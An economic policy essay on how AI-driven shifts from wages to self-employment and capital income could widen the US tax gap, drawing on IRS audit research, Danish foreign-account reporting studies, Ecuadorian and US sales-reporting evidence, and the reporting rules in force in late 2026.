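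Danish auditors found much less underreporting than American auditors. For self-employment income that no third party reported, the amount they found missing was 11.6 percent of what people declared, or about 10 percent of the true amount, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Neither country's figure is adjusted for income the auditors missed. Danes may be more honest, or American auditors may audit more thoroughly, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

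Some of the misreporting is accidental. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed experts for *Sole Proprietor Compliance* (2023). The experts said that sole proprietors may find tax guidance too technical and may be confused about income from online platforms. Better guidance or software could fix these errors, and AI systems that keep accounts might help. Guyton and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of sole proprietors under-report, so the rest either declare their income correctly or hide it from auditors too.

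### Moving a trillion dollars off the payroll

As a rough calculation, suppose $1 trillion a year moves from wages to self-employment income that no third party reports to the IRS. At the 1 percent misreporting rate for wages, people would have misreported $10 billion of it. At the 55 percent rate, they would misreport $550 billion, which is $540 billion more. If the tax rate on that additional misreported income is 30 percent, the government loses $162 billion a year.

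The 30 percent rate is close to what the data imply. Guyton and colleagues estimate that Americans hid $975 billion of income a year in 2008–2013 and failed to pay about $300 billion in tax on it, which is 31 percent. The IRS says that one percentage point of compliance is worth about $46 billion, so a loss of $162 billion would cut the compliance rate from 85 percent to between 81 and 82 percent.

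If the $1 trillion becomes dividends and interest that banks and brokers report in full, people misreport 6 percent of it, or $60 billion. That is $50 billion more than before, so at the same 30 percent rate the government loses another $15 billion in tax. The table also shows three less pessimistic versions of the self-employment case.

| Where the $1 trillion goes | Share misreported | Extra hidden income | Tax lost at 30% |
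|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment, at the IRS's rate | 55% | $540 billion | $162 billion |
| Self-employment, at the rate US auditors found | 37% | $360 billion | $108 billion |
| Self-employment, half of it reported by clients | 30.5% | $295 billion | $89 billion |
| Self-employment, at the rate Danish auditors found | 10% | $90 billion | $27 billion |
| Dividends and interest | 6% | $50 billion | $15 billion |

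The $162 billion is best read as an upper bound, because today's sole proprietors are a self-selected group and people who lose office jobs to AI may be more honest. But the Danish audits suggest that the opportunity to evade tax matters more than character, so this possible difference justifies only a somewhat lower estimate.

Many of the new freelancers would work for companies or platforms that report what they pay. The third row of the table assumes that clients report half the income and that people misreport 6 percent of that half. The 6 percent figure is probably too low, because clients do not report a freelancer's costs.

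The 55 percent is an average over all sole proprietors, including some whose clients already report to the IRS, so it is not a strict ceiling. A freelancer paid entirely by households, or by businesses that each pay less than the new $2,000 reporting threshold, might hide more than the average. The calculation also assumes that total income stays the same, and that people whom AI displaces earn as much on their own as before. If they earn less, the government loses revenue even if they declare everything.

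The dividend row shows a small loss only because it keeps the tax rate at 30 percent. If the law taxed the dividends at 15 percent, the government would collect $141 billion on the $1 trillion, compared with $297 billion when it was wages. The loss of $156 billion is almost as large as in the worst self-employment case. If the calculation changes the rate first, the lower rate accounts for all but $7.5 billion of that loss. Corporate tax on the profits behind the dividends would make up part of it. Better enforcement would help mainly in the self-employment case, where the loss comes from underreporting.

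### Capital income, type by type

How much of each type of capital income the IRS can see depends mainly on whether someone independent of the owner reports it. The rates in the table come from different kinds of study by the IRS and its researchers, so small differences between them mean little.

| Type of income | Who reports it to the IRS | Share misreported | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
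| Dividends and interest | Banks and brokers | 3% | Random audits of individuals |
| Gains on assets | Brokers, for some sales | 5% | Random audits of individuals |
| Rents | Mostly nobody | 55% | IRS average for all income with little or no reporting |
| Profits of pass-through businesses | The business itself | 5% | Random audits of individuals |
| The same, S corporations only | The business itself | 19.5% | Random audits of the businesses |
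| Company profits | The company itself | 12–18% | IRS tax gap studies |

Dividends and interest are the easiest income for the IRS to see. The main exception used to be money in foreign accounts, which foreign banks didn't start reporting to the IRS until 2014.

Gains on assets are harder to check because the taxable amount is the sale price minus what the owner paid. Brokers have had to report both figures since 2011, but only for some assets. An owner who sells a private business or a building may have the only record of what it cost.

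Landlords, like freelancers, report their own income. Households that rent a flat don't report their rent to the IRS, and the landlord also reports the repairs, interest and other costs that reduce the taxable amount. In 2012 Americans declared so many costs and losses that their total net rental income was negative.

Pass-through businesses matter most for a future with many small AI-assisted companies. Americans mostly organise them as partnerships or S corporations, which are companies that have opted for pass-through taxation. In 2017 two-thirds of S corporations had a single owner, so the profit statements they sent the IRS were not an independent check on the owner's tax return.

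The IRS audited 4,515 randomly chosen S corporations for tax years 2003 and 2004. Guyton and colleagues estimate from these audits that S corporations under-reported their true net income by 19.5 percent, without adjusting for what the auditors missed. Firms with one or two owners under-reported by about 25 percent and those with more owners by about 12.5 percent, which fits the idea that it is harder to cheat when more people know. Among smaller S corporations whose owners' incomes were in the top 10 percent but below the top 0.5 percent, the rate was about 30 percent. Many of these owners were skilled professionals working for themselves, probably the closest match in the data to a designer with her own AI-assisted company. The rate for sole proprietors was 37 percent on the same unadjusted basis.

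Overstated deductions made up 69 percent of the misreporting and hidden sales 26 percent. The S corporations hid only 0.3 percent of their sales, but because profit is a small part of sales, this came to about 5 percent of their net income. Reports from clients would not reveal overstated deductions, so they would miss most of the misreporting.

The 19.5 percent leaves out another common practice, in which owners label their own pay as profit to avoid payroll taxes. Guyton and colleagues exclude it because the income still appears on the owner's return and is subject to income tax. The lost payroll tax is hard to classify in the scheme used here. It resembles a tax-base effect because the income is visible, but the owner has broken a rule about reasonable pay, which an auditor can enforce.

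Companies that pay corporate tax report their own profits. The IRS (2024) attributes $44 billion of the 2022 tax gap to misreported corporate tax, $25 billion from large companies and $19 billion from small ones. The figure for large companies is less certain because it comes from old audits of companies the IRS had picked out as risky, adjusted to represent the rest. If AI raised the profits of a few big companies, the misreporting rate on those profits would probably be several times the rate on wages, but well below the rate on freelance income.

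### Income the law leaves untaxed

Much capital income escapes tax without anyone hiding it. A shareholder who has not sold her shares has no gain to declare, so an audit would find no underreporting. The revenue is lost because the tax base excludes unrealized gains, so withholding and third-party reporting would recover none of it unless the law changed.

Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, estimate the size of several types of untaxed income for 2019, including profits that companies retain. In the largest businesses they compare, the shares of profit that belonged to Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg came to about $16 billion before tax. The companies paid no dividends and the five men sold few shares at a gain, so almost none of this reached their personal tax returns. The companies still owed corporate tax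 on it.

Partnerships escape tax in a different way, through rules that let them deduct the cost of assets faster than the assets wear out. Suppose a partnership earns $1 million before equipment costs and spends $1 million on machines that last five years. The machines lose about $200,000 of value in the first year, so its real profit is $800,000. Under the 2019 rules it could deduct the full $1 million at once and report no profit. It would pay more tax in later years, when it had no deductions left for those machines, but a partnership that keeps buying equipment can keep putting the tax off. Piketty and colleagues calculate that such rules exempted about half of all partnership income from tax in 2019.

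| Income in 2019 | Share of US national income |
|---|---|
| Hidden income (tax evasion) | 4.6% |
| Partnership income exempt through fast deductions | 2.2% |
| S corporation income exempt in the same way | 1.0–1.7% |
| Profits kept by other companies | 3.1% |
| Investment income inside retirement accounts | 6.7% |

The S corporation range reflects a later revision of the official data. Even at the lower figure, the three kinds of business income come to 6.3 percent of national income, more than all evasion. The table overstates how much income the law leaves permanently untaxed, because companies pay corporate tax on profits they keep and many retirement savers pay tax when they withdraw the money. It also excludes unrealised gains beyond those retained profits, because national income does not count them. The economist David Splinter supports that convention, arguing that changes in asset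 prices are volatile and do not meaningfully measure economic income. These gains may still matter to a government that wants revenue from shareholders, because they determine how much shareholders would owe if they sold.

Fast deductions could matter more if firms replace staff with equipment. A business that pays $1 million in wages deducts $1 million, but its workers owe tax on the money straight away. A business that spends the same sum on computers also deducts it, but the tax falls on the profits of the firms that make them.

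### Hidden income at the top

If AI moves income from workers to business owners, much of it will go to people with very high incomes. Such people appear unusually honest in the random audits for 2006–2013. Guyton and colleagues pooled 105,167 of these audits, including 12,003 of people in the top 1 percent of declared incomes. Auditors found that most income groups had left 4 to 5 percent of their income off their returns, but the top 0.01 percent had left off only 0.6 percent.

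Guyton and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. The IRS also audits people it suspects, and in 2007–2013 it audited about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year. In those audits alone, auditors proposed $967 million a year in extra tax, or 1.2 percent of what the whole group owed. But the random audits implied that the whole group had underpaid by less than 0.05 percent.

Random audits also missed nearly all money hidden abroad. Between 2009 and 2015, the IRS let people with undeclared foreign accounts avoid prosecution by coming forward. It had already checked 98 of them for foreign accounts in random audits and caught fewer than five. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the auditors generally could not see the accounts.

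The larger gap is in audits of pass-through businesses. An auditor checking an individual's return usually accepted the profits the business reported, and examined the business's books in fewer than 4 percent of cases. This matters little for most people, who get less than 5 percent of their income from such businesses, but the highest earners get about 45 percent from them.

To estimate what the audits missed, Guyton and colleagues added hidden foreign income and pass-through profits under three sets of assumptions. In the central version, they assumed that pass-through businesses under-report 20 percent of their profits, whatever the owner's income. The table shows the results before any adjustment for other income that auditors missed.

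| | Random audits only | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent's share of all hidden income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Share of their own income that the top 1 percent hide | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The additions raise total hidden income by only 11 to 29 percent, so they affect estimates of who hides income more than estimates of the total. In the central version, pass-through businesses contribute more than twice as much as foreign accounts.

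The results depend heavily on assumptions, the most doubtful of which concerns big private businesses. Among the largest tenth of S corporations, those with owners in the top 0.1 percent under-reported only about 5 percent of their profits, according to the 2003–2004 audits. These firms may have reported honestly, or general auditors may have lacked the time and training to check them. Guyton and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because owners of these firms were the most likely to use a type of insurance scheme that the IRS regards as abusive. In such a scheme, a business pays premiums to an insurer that its owner has set up in a tax haven, and deducts them as a cost. The use of these schemes shows that some owners avoided tax in ways that auditors had missed, but not how much tax they avoided.

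### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

Gerald Auten and David Splinter think that the rich account for a smaller share of hidden income. Their estimates in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024) imply that the top 1 percent's share has held steady at about 18 percent. Guyton and colleagues put it at 21.9 to 39.4 percent once they include the IRS's adjustment for missed income. The low end of that range is only about four points above Auten and Splinter's figure.

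Researchers disagree partly about how to divide the income that auditors missed among taxpayers. The IRS designed its method to estimate a national total, and the method gives little information about whose income it was. In an early version of their study, Guyton and colleagues multiplied every auditor's findings by the same few factors. Auten and Splinter objected that a person with a large amount of detected evasion probably had a thorough auditor who missed little, so multiplying that amount by three exaggerates evasion at the top. Reck and colleagues replied that the opposite error also occurs, because the adjustment is too small for people whose auditors found little. When they gave smaller multipliers to people with more detected evasion, the top 1 percent's estimated evasion fell if they applied the multipliers to total income, and rose or barely changed if they applied them to each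 type of income separately. They prefer the second approach because it is closer to how the IRS works.

The argument is also about how to rank people. In a 2023 reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Splinter cited earlier work by Andrew Johns and Joel Slemrod, who found that only 5 percent of under-reporting went to the top 1 percent by reported income. But someone who earns $2 million and declares $100,000 is not in the top 1 percent by reported income, so this ranking leaves the biggest evaders out of the group. Guyton and colleagues rank people by estimated true income for this reason. Slemrod told a journalist that he was not sure which side was citing his paper correctly, and that newer research had made it out of date anyway, according to the Australian Financial Review's *What if the 1pc aren’t getting that much richer?* (2024).

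Splinter has since argued, with William Gorman and Jamie McGuire, that the bottom fifth of the income distribution has a noncompliance rate four times that of the top 1 percent. This estimate covers the whole tax gap and relies on random audits and certain IRS assumptions, so it could have the blind spot that Guyton and colleagues describe. Still, it suggests that evasion is not only a problem among the rich, which matters especially if AI leaves many people with small, irregular incomes.

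Guyton and colleagues have the better case that audits understate evasion at the top, because there is direct evidence that the audits missed foreign accounts and rarely looked inside pass-through businesses. The size of the understatement is still uncertain. Their central estimate of the share of income that the top 1 percent hide fell from above 20 percent in the 2021 paper to 17.1 percent, on a comparable basis, in the 2025 version, with a range that depends on further assumptions.

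The dispute over evasion also explains little of the disagreement about how much inequality has grown. Piketty and colleagues and Auten and Splinter disagree about how much the top 1 percent's share of income has risen since 1979. Piketty and colleagues attribute 5 percent of that disagreement to evasion and 41 percent to business income that tax law exempts, which is again a question about the tax base.

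Guyton and colleagues attribute the concentration of sophisticated evasion among people with the highest incomes to its cost. Suppose a scheme costs $100,000 a year in fees and hides 20 percent of a person's income from a 37 percent tax. Someone who earns $300,000 would save only $22,200, while someone who earns $10 million would save $740,000. The break-even income is about $1.35 million. Guyton and colleagues do not discuss AI, but if AI systems did the work of the lawyers and accountants and cut the fees to $10,000, the break-even income would fall to about $135,000. Schemes that only the rich use today could then spread to ordinary owners of small companies, and estimates of those owners' evasion based on past audits would be too low.

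The IRS is poorly placed to notice such a change. It last audited a random sample of partnerships for 1982, and its audit rate for partnerships and S corporations fell by more than 80 percent between 2011 and 2019, to about one return in 2,000. Over the past four decades, the share of the top 1 percent's income that comes from these businesses has grown from 11 to 36 percent.

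## What happened when banks, platforms and customers had to report income

Tax authorities can audit only a small share of businesses each year, so if income shifts away from wages, they will mostly depend on someone other than an employer to report it. Over the past two decades, governments have required foreign banks, card processors and online platforms to report what people receive, and the Brazilian state of São Paulo has rewarded shoppers who help with reporting. Reports from foreign banks brought most of the wealth that Danes had hidden abroad within reach of the tax authority. Reports on business sales raised much less money, because many owners who declared more sales also declared more costs.

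### Foreign bank accounts

Until the mid-2010s, a tax authority usually learned about a foreign account only by requesting information from the other country, and it had to suspect the owner first. In 2014 the OECD drew up the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which replaced these requests with routine reports. Banks and other financial firms report the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds of accounts that belong to people living abroad. Those firms' government sends the reports to the owner's home country every year. More than 100 countries take part, and most, including Switzerland, began in 2018. The United States runs a separate system that makes foreign institutions report their American customers to the IRS.

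*Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) matched the reports Denmark received with tax returns, wealth records and bank transfers for the whole population. It estimates that automatic information exchange closed about 70 percent of the offshore tax gap.

The largest part of the effect came from people who moved their money home. Boas and colleagues compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in tax havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as fees and wages. The new rules gave nobody a reason to change the second kind. The two had moved in parallel since 2005, but after the G20 governments endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts doubled relative to the others. The recipients' recorded wealth in Denmark rose by the full amount while their declared foreign wealth did not fall, so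 they had almost certainly been hiding the money. Nearly all of the increase came from the richest 1 percent. Each 100 kroner brought home added about 2 kroner a year to the owners' tax bills, for a total of some 200 million kroner a year.

Other people left their money abroad and started to declare the income. The number of Danes declaring foreign interest or dividends rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. Declarations jumped in 2016 for accounts in countries that joined the scheme that year, and in 2017 for accounts in countries that joined a year later, which is strong evidence that the reports caused the increase. Most of the people who started declaring had small accounts.

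The reports also let auditors check what taxpayers had declared. In 3,655 cases, foreign banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more interest and dividends than the taxpayer had declared. The Danish tax authority, SKAT, audited nearly all of the 100 largest cases and a random sample of the rest. Scaled up to all 3,655 cases, the results imply that 78 percent of the taxpayers had declared too little.

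Boas and colleagues estimate that without automatic exchange, Danes would have held about 27 billion kroner of undeclared wealth in their own names abroad in 2019. They get almost the same figure by scaling up an older estimate for 2007 in line with the size of the economy.

| What happened to the wealth | Billion kroner | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Owners moved it to Denmark | 10.5 | 38% |
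| Owners left it abroad and declared it | 6.0 | 22% |
| Undeclared, but auditors can now find it | 3.6 | 13% |
| Still out of reach | About 7 | 27% |

SKAT could tax the 3.6 billion kroner of wealth if it did enough audits. The audits in the study dealt with less than a third of it, so automatic exchange had actually closed 64 percent of the gap. Given the statistical uncertainty, the full effect could be between 54 and 93 percent. The estimates also leave out wealth held through companies, which makes up almost half of the foreign wealth that banks reported for Danish households. A small set of audits of such companies found a similar rate of evasion.

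### Why foreign reports work less well than domestic ones

Danes declare almost all the income that Danish employers and banks report, but they left out at least 16 percent of the interest and dividends that foreign banks reported in 2019. SKAT, the Danish tax agency, fills in tax returns with domestic data but not foreign data, partly because the foreign reports are unreliable. It could match only 68 percent of them to a particular person with near certainty. Among the 100 people with the largest gaps between the bank's figure and their own, only about 45 percent had declared too little. In many of the other cases, the bank had reported the wrong amount or currency, or the taxpayer had entered the income in the wrong box.

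Some banks send no report at all. Boas and colleagues identified 20,383 Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020, and who therefore certainly had one. SKAT held a matching report for only 48 percent of them. After allowing for the reports that SKAT cannot match, they estimate that banks had failed to report about 30 percent of these people:

(68 − 48) / 68 ≈ 30%

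The missing accounts were smaller than average and held about 17 percent of the group's foreign wealth. Denmark cannot inspect a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's government gains no revenue by making its banks report Danes' accounts accurately.

The CRS also excludes property, precious metals and shares in unlisted companies, and some owners have responded by buying property abroad. The United States does not take part, and some account holders have moved their money there. Using data from five countries, Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* that the standard covers up to 70 percent of households' offshore financial wealth. This figure includes both declared and undeclared wealth, so its similarity to the Danish 70 percent is a coincidence. The researchers asked 34 governments for totals, and 19 refused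 or did not reply.

Denmark is a favourable case because its tax authority has unusually good records to compare with the banks' reports. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, warn that developing countries less able to process the reports may benefit less. Still, the Danish results suggest that governments could keep track of most interest and dividends if AI moved income from wages to financial assets. Business profits are harder to track because no one outside a business knows its profit, whereas a bank knows roughly how much taxable income an account produces.

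### Reporting sales does not settle profit

In 2011, Ecuador's tax authority began large-scale checks of companies' declared sales against totals drawn from their customers' reported purchases and data from credit-card firms, customs and banks. It then told almost 8,000 companies that they had declared too little for 2008, 2009 or 2010 and asked them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10 to 20 percent did. Some of the others never received the message, and legal obstacles made it hard to prosecute the rest.

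When the message included the authority's own figure for sales, 36 percent of the companies that did reply raised their declared sales to exactly that figure. On average, those that replied closed 93 cents of every dollar of the gap between their figure and the authority's, compared with 36 cents when the message gave no figure. In both cases they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of extra sales.

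The sample message that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce shows declared sales of $190,500 and known sales of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. Ecuadorian companies paid 25 percent tax on profits after giving employees 15 percent of them. If the company in the sample added $64,800 to its sales and nothing to its costs, it would owe another $13,770 in tax. If it also added 96 percent of the $64,800 to its costs, it would owe only another $551.

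Some of the extra costs may have been real. Companies and their accountants told Carrillo and colleagues that they watched the ratio of profit to sales, because auditors look for unusually low ratios. A company that wants to declare little profit can therefore hide some sales and some real costs together, so that it looks like a smaller business with a normal margin. Once it has to admit the sales, it can declare the real costs too. But more than a quarter of the companies had originally declared no sales, and they most often put the extra costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which inspectors find hard to check. This suggests much of the increase was false. Whether the costs were real or false, the government gained little revenue.

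Even good records of purchases would not have solved the problem, because a tax authority needs a minimum for a company's sales and a maximum for its costs to establish its minimum profit. Outside reports set a minimum for sales, since a company that declares less contradicts them. But reports from suppliers also set a minimum for costs, not a maximum, because a company may have real costs that no supplier reported.

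American small businesses reacted similarly to a milder reform. Since 2011, card processors and payment networks such as PayPal have reported businesses' receipts to the IRS on Form 1099-K. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) used the tax returns of all US sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012 and found a small overall effect. Only about 5 percent of sole proprietors received the form in its first year. Among these, Slemrod and colleagues focused on people who declared receipts equal to or just above the amount on the form, since they were the most likely to have changed their returns because of it. The form caused up to 30 percent of this group to declare business income for the first time. Those who had already been declaring it raised their declared receipts by up to 24 percent and their declared expenses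 by up to 13 percent.

Slemrod and colleagues conclude that the extra expenses largely offset the extra receipts. The two percentages alone imply a smaller offset, because if a business's expenses are no larger than its receipts, a 13 percent rise in expenses cancels at most about half of a 24 percent rise in receipts. The conclusion fits new filers better, because they were much more likely than others to declare expenses exactly equal to their receipts, which leaves no profit to tax.

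A freelancer who works with AI may have less room to overstate costs. Suppose a designer has $72,000 of sales and pays $6,000 for AI subscriptions and equipment. If she claimed $65,000 in costs, that would be far more than other designers claim, whereas a shop with the same sales could plausibly spend that much on stock. Sales reports should therefore be a better guide to her profit than they were to Ecuadorian companies' profits. This would help only if the tax authority compared similar businesses and followed up. Even so, overstated deductions made up most of the misreporting that the IRS found in S corporations.

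Electronic invoicing could set the missing upper limit on the costs a business can claim. Since 2019 Italy has made businesses send their invoices through a government system, which passes them on to the customer. A tax authority with such a system can reject any purchase that has no matching invoice, so a business that wants to invent a purchase needs a supplier willing to declare the sale. Owners can still pass off private purchases as business costs. EU countries agreed in 2025 to require electronic invoices for sales between businesses in different member states from July 2030. The United States has no comparable system.

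### Paying customers to ask for receipts

None of these records covers a household that pays a shop in cash. São Paulo tried to fill this gap by giving consumers tax rebates and lottery tickets for collecting receipts. Consumers could also check whether the shop had reported the sale and complain if it had not. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, Naritomi (2019) found that shops' reported sales rose by at least 21 percent over four years. Shops also reported higher expenses, but the state's tax revenue still rose by 9.3 percent after paying for the rewards.

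The scheme had a weakness, because the reward was smaller than the tax. If a shop owes 10 reais of tax on a sale and the customer's reward would be worth 2, both gain if the customer accepts a 5-real discount instead of a receipt. Naritomi expected that shops might offer such deals. She thinks the scheme worked anyway because it is hard to hide deals with many different customers, any of whom may complain, and because people overvalue lottery tickets.

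These reasons apply less to freelancers. A shop with thousands of customers cannot easily bargain with each one in secret, but a designer with 15 household clients already agrees a price with each. Any reward would have to compete with the discount she could offer. The scheme's success in shops is therefore weak evidence that it would work for personal services.

### Online platforms

Platforms seem well placed to replace employers as reporters, because a single company handles payments to many sellers. Airbnb agreed to start sharing Danish hosts' income with the country's tax authority in July 2019. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School estimated the earnings of about 22,000 Copenhagen hosts from their listings and reviews, and compared them with the hosts' tax returns. According to the ROCKWOOL Foundation's *Most Copenhagen Airbnb hosts did not report their income to tax authorities*,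 93 percent of hosts who owed tax in 2018 declared no rental income. In 2019, more than 87 percent still declared none, and the average host's undeclared income fell by only 8 percent.

This result comes from the first six months of the agreement, when hosts still had to enter the income on their tax returns themselves and may not have known what SKAT could see. The researchers also had to identify many hosts by first name and rough location, and they estimated the income, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Airbnb has reported hosts' income to SKAT automatically since 2021, which could have a much larger effect. People also respond to learning that SKAT has the reports. In June 2018, about 8 percent of those who got a SKAT letter about foreign bank accounts corrected their 2016 return, compared with under 1 percent of similar people who got none.

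Andrea Schneider and Marcel Garz found that the agreement reduced the number of properties on Airbnb by 14 percent, according to ICOHN's *More expensive and smaller supply of short-term accommodation in Denmark* (2023). The listings do not show whether the owners who left stopped renting or moved to a site that did not report to SKAT.

Since 2023 an EU law, DAC7, has required platforms to report their sellers to tax authorities, which share the data with one another. It covers property rental, personal services, sales of goods and vehicle rental, according to the Dutch tax authority's *DAC7 for sellers*. For goods, platforms may leave out sellers with fewer than 30 sales a year worth no more than €2,000 in total. Services have no such threshold, so a platform must report a freelance designer however little the designer earns.

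Nobody has yet measured how much tax DAC7 brings in. The EU's latest official evaluation of its tax-data laws, which covers 2018 to 2023, does not include an estimate. The older laws, which cover bank accounts, other cross-border income and multinational companies, raise 5 to 10 billion euros a year, according to a European Commission report described in Bloomberg Tax's *EU Data Exchange Programs Boost Tax Revenue by Billions* (2025). An earlier Commission evaluation found that tax authorities were receiving much more data, but their capacity to use it had not grown to match.

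DAC7 misses some people who earn a lot online. Juan Manuel Vázquez, who wrote his doctoral thesis on EU policy towards platforms, told the University of Amsterdam (2025) that influencers currently have a better chance of evading tax than people who sell second-hand baby clothes.

### The rules in late 2026

American and European lawmakers have been cutting back on reporting, mainly to save businesses money. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed to drop the 30-sale limit for goods and raise the money threshold to €3,000. The European Commission (2026) expects this to end reporting on more than 10 million sellers, most of whom probably owe no tax on used goods. It would not affect freelancers who sell services. The Commission announced that the change will save platforms €678 million, but its *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) puts the cost of all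 DAC7 reporting at about €452 million a year. The savings figure may be larger because it covers more than one year.

The proposal would also create a tool to check whether a tax number belongs to the person a platform or bank is reporting. The tool would be mandatory for tax authorities but optional for the firms that send the reports. It would address the problem that left SKAT unable to match a third of its foreign bank reports, though it would help more if banks and platforms had to check numbers before sending them. All EU governments must agree to the proposal. According to PwC's *European Commission proposes recast of all Directives on Administrative Cooperation* (2026), Ireland, which chairs the negotiations, wanted a deal by the end of 2026 so that the changes could take effect in January 2028. The law firm Matheson's *Recasting DAC* (2026) describes early disagreements between governments.

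In the United States, payment networks originally had to file a 1099-K only for sellers with more than $20,000 in payments and more than 200 transactions in a year. Congress lowered the threshold to $600 in 2021, but the IRS repeatedly delayed the change, and the tax law of July 2025 restored the original rule. The same law raised the threshold for clients' own reports. GAO notes that the IRS will no longer receive the millions of extra forms it had expected, and that by February 2026 the IRS had not produced the analysis of 1099-K data that GAO had asked for.

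The 200-transaction rule suits people who sell many cheap things, but it exempts many well-paid freelancers. Suppose a designer earns her entire $72,000 income from 150 jobs found through a marketplace that also handles the payments. She is under the limit, so the marketplace doesn't have to report her income to the IRS. Her clients don't have to either, because the 1099-K replaced their own reports for payments made through a card or payment network. A European platform would have to report the full amount.

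Crypto exchanges are the newest businesses required to report their customers' transactions. EU exchanges have had to collect this data since January 2026, and governments will share it for the first time in 2027. *Online platform reporting* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Tax Adviser, says that Britain's tax authority, HMRC, now receives large volumes of data each year from online platforms and crypto firms, and tells accountants to expect more warning letters and enquiries. American exchanges that hold customers' assets have had to report sales since 2025. That year Congress cancelled a rule that would have extended this duty to decentralised services, which let people trade without handing over their assets.

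Since April 2026, Britain has also required people with more than £50,000 a year from self-employment and property to keep digital records and send HMRC a summary every quarter. The threshold is due to fall to £30,000 in 2027 and £20,000 in 2028. Digital records should reduce mistakes and lost receipts, but taxpayers still supply the information themselves.

### Withholding without an employer

People whose income is reported can still spend the tax money before it is due, so some governments also make platforms deduct tax. Mexico has required platforms to withhold income tax from individual sellers since 2020, and Italy makes rental sites that handle payments withhold 21 percent of the rent on short lets.

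American platforms have no general duty to withhold tax. In 2020 GAO recommended a voluntary system in which a company could withhold tax from a sole proprietor's payments if both agreed. GAO thinks the burden of making quarterly payments may reduce compliance. The IRS did not act, so in 2023 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring it. Congress had not done so by February 2026.

A voluntary scheme would mainly attract people who intend to pay but find it hard to save. Sellers who hide income would not sign up, so the scheme would recover little of the roughly $80 billion a year that the IRS loses to underreporting by sole proprietors. It could do more to reduce the tax that people declare but don't pay.

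A compulsory scheme would have to allow for costs. If a platform withheld 10 percent of sales, it would take $7,200 from a designer with $72,000 of sales and $6,000 of costs, or 11 percent of her profit. It would take the same amount from a courier with the same sales but $40,000 of costs, or 22.5 percent of his profit. Freelancers who sell AI-assisted office work generally have low costs, so a flat rate would suit them better than it would suit couriers or shops.

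### Who could report income earned with AI

Most people who work for themselves with AI still get paid in ordinary money, and many firms could see the payments. Whether those firms have to report the payments varies, and the table shows the general rules in late 2026.

| Who could report | What they see | Must they tell the IRS? | Must they tell EU tax authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business client who pays directly | Its own payments | Yes, from $2,000 a year | Depends on the country |
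| Card processor | All card sales | Yes | Only for sellers with many cross-border payments, for value-added tax |
| Marketplace that handles payments | All sales on its site | Only above $20,000 and 200 transactions | Yes, for the activities that DAC7 covers |
| Crypto exchange | Customers' trades on the exchange | Yes | Yes |
| AI company | What the customer spends on AI | No | No |
| Household client | Its own payments | No | Usually not |

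In the United States, the cheapest improvement would be to make marketplaces report all pay for services, as European marketplaces already do. This would cover the designer with 150 jobs without adding reports on people who sell old furniture.

If an AI company's system found a freelancer's clients, agreed prices and collected the money, the company would know as much about her sales as a marketplace does and could usefully report them. Existing rules may not require this, however. DAC7 covers software that connects sellers with buyers, and exempts software that only processes payments or displays advertisements. An AI system that searches the web and sends offers on one designer's behalf looks more like her assistant than a marketplace, so its operator could argue that it doesn't have to report her sales.

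The definition of a service could also leave gaps. Under DAC7, a personal service is work that individuals do at a customer's request, and goods are physical objects. A designer who makes logos to order is covered, but if she sells AI-made templates for download, she probably is not, because a template is neither a physical object nor work done for a particular customer. If an AI system handled every order without her, a platform could argue that no individual had done any work. Legislators could close both gaps by basing the definition on who receives the money instead of who does the work.

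Reports would also have to name the right person. An AI system has no tax number, and one owner could run many systems, each with its own seller account. If platforms counted each account as a separate seller, an owner could keep every account below the reporting threshold. Bank reporting has faced a similar problem with shell companies. Under the CRS, when a company mainly holds investments, banks must report the people who control it. A similar rule for AI systems would require platforms to identify the person who ultimately receives the money.

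### Routes around the reports

Foreign platforms are the easiest way for a freelancer to avoid domestic reporting. DAC7 also applies to platforms outside the EU that have sellers inside it, but the Danish bank data suggest that governments can't fully rely on such rules. Foreign banks failed to report about 30 percent of the Danes in the sample, even though banks need a licence and can lose it. A small website with no office in Europe risks less by not reporting. The OECD is consulting on its model rules for platforms, including a possible exemption for small ones, according to PwC's *EC proposes a more proportionate approach to administrative cooperation and tax compliance* (2026). If AI makes it cheap to build a marketplace, there could be many more small platforms, and such an exemption would cover more income than it would today.

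A freelancer who is paid in crypto can keep it in a wallet she controls, with no exchange to report it. An exchange is involved only when she sells the crypto for ordinary money, and its report may mislead the tax authority. If a client pays her $1,000 in a token pegged to the dollar and she sells it the same day, the exchange reports a $1,000 sale. An inspector would see an asset sold without a gain and might not realise that the $1,000 was pay for work.

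Barter leaves even less of a record. A designer's AI system could swap a $500 logo for $500 of bookkeeping from another freelancer's system. Both freelancers would owe tax on $500 of income, but no money would change hands. People rarely barter today because it is hard to find someone who has what they need and wants what they offer, but AI systems could do that search almost for free. In the United States, organised barter exchanges must report their members' trades to the IRS, but two people who trade directly do not have to. Barter is unlikely to replace much cash income because freelancers still need money for rent and food.

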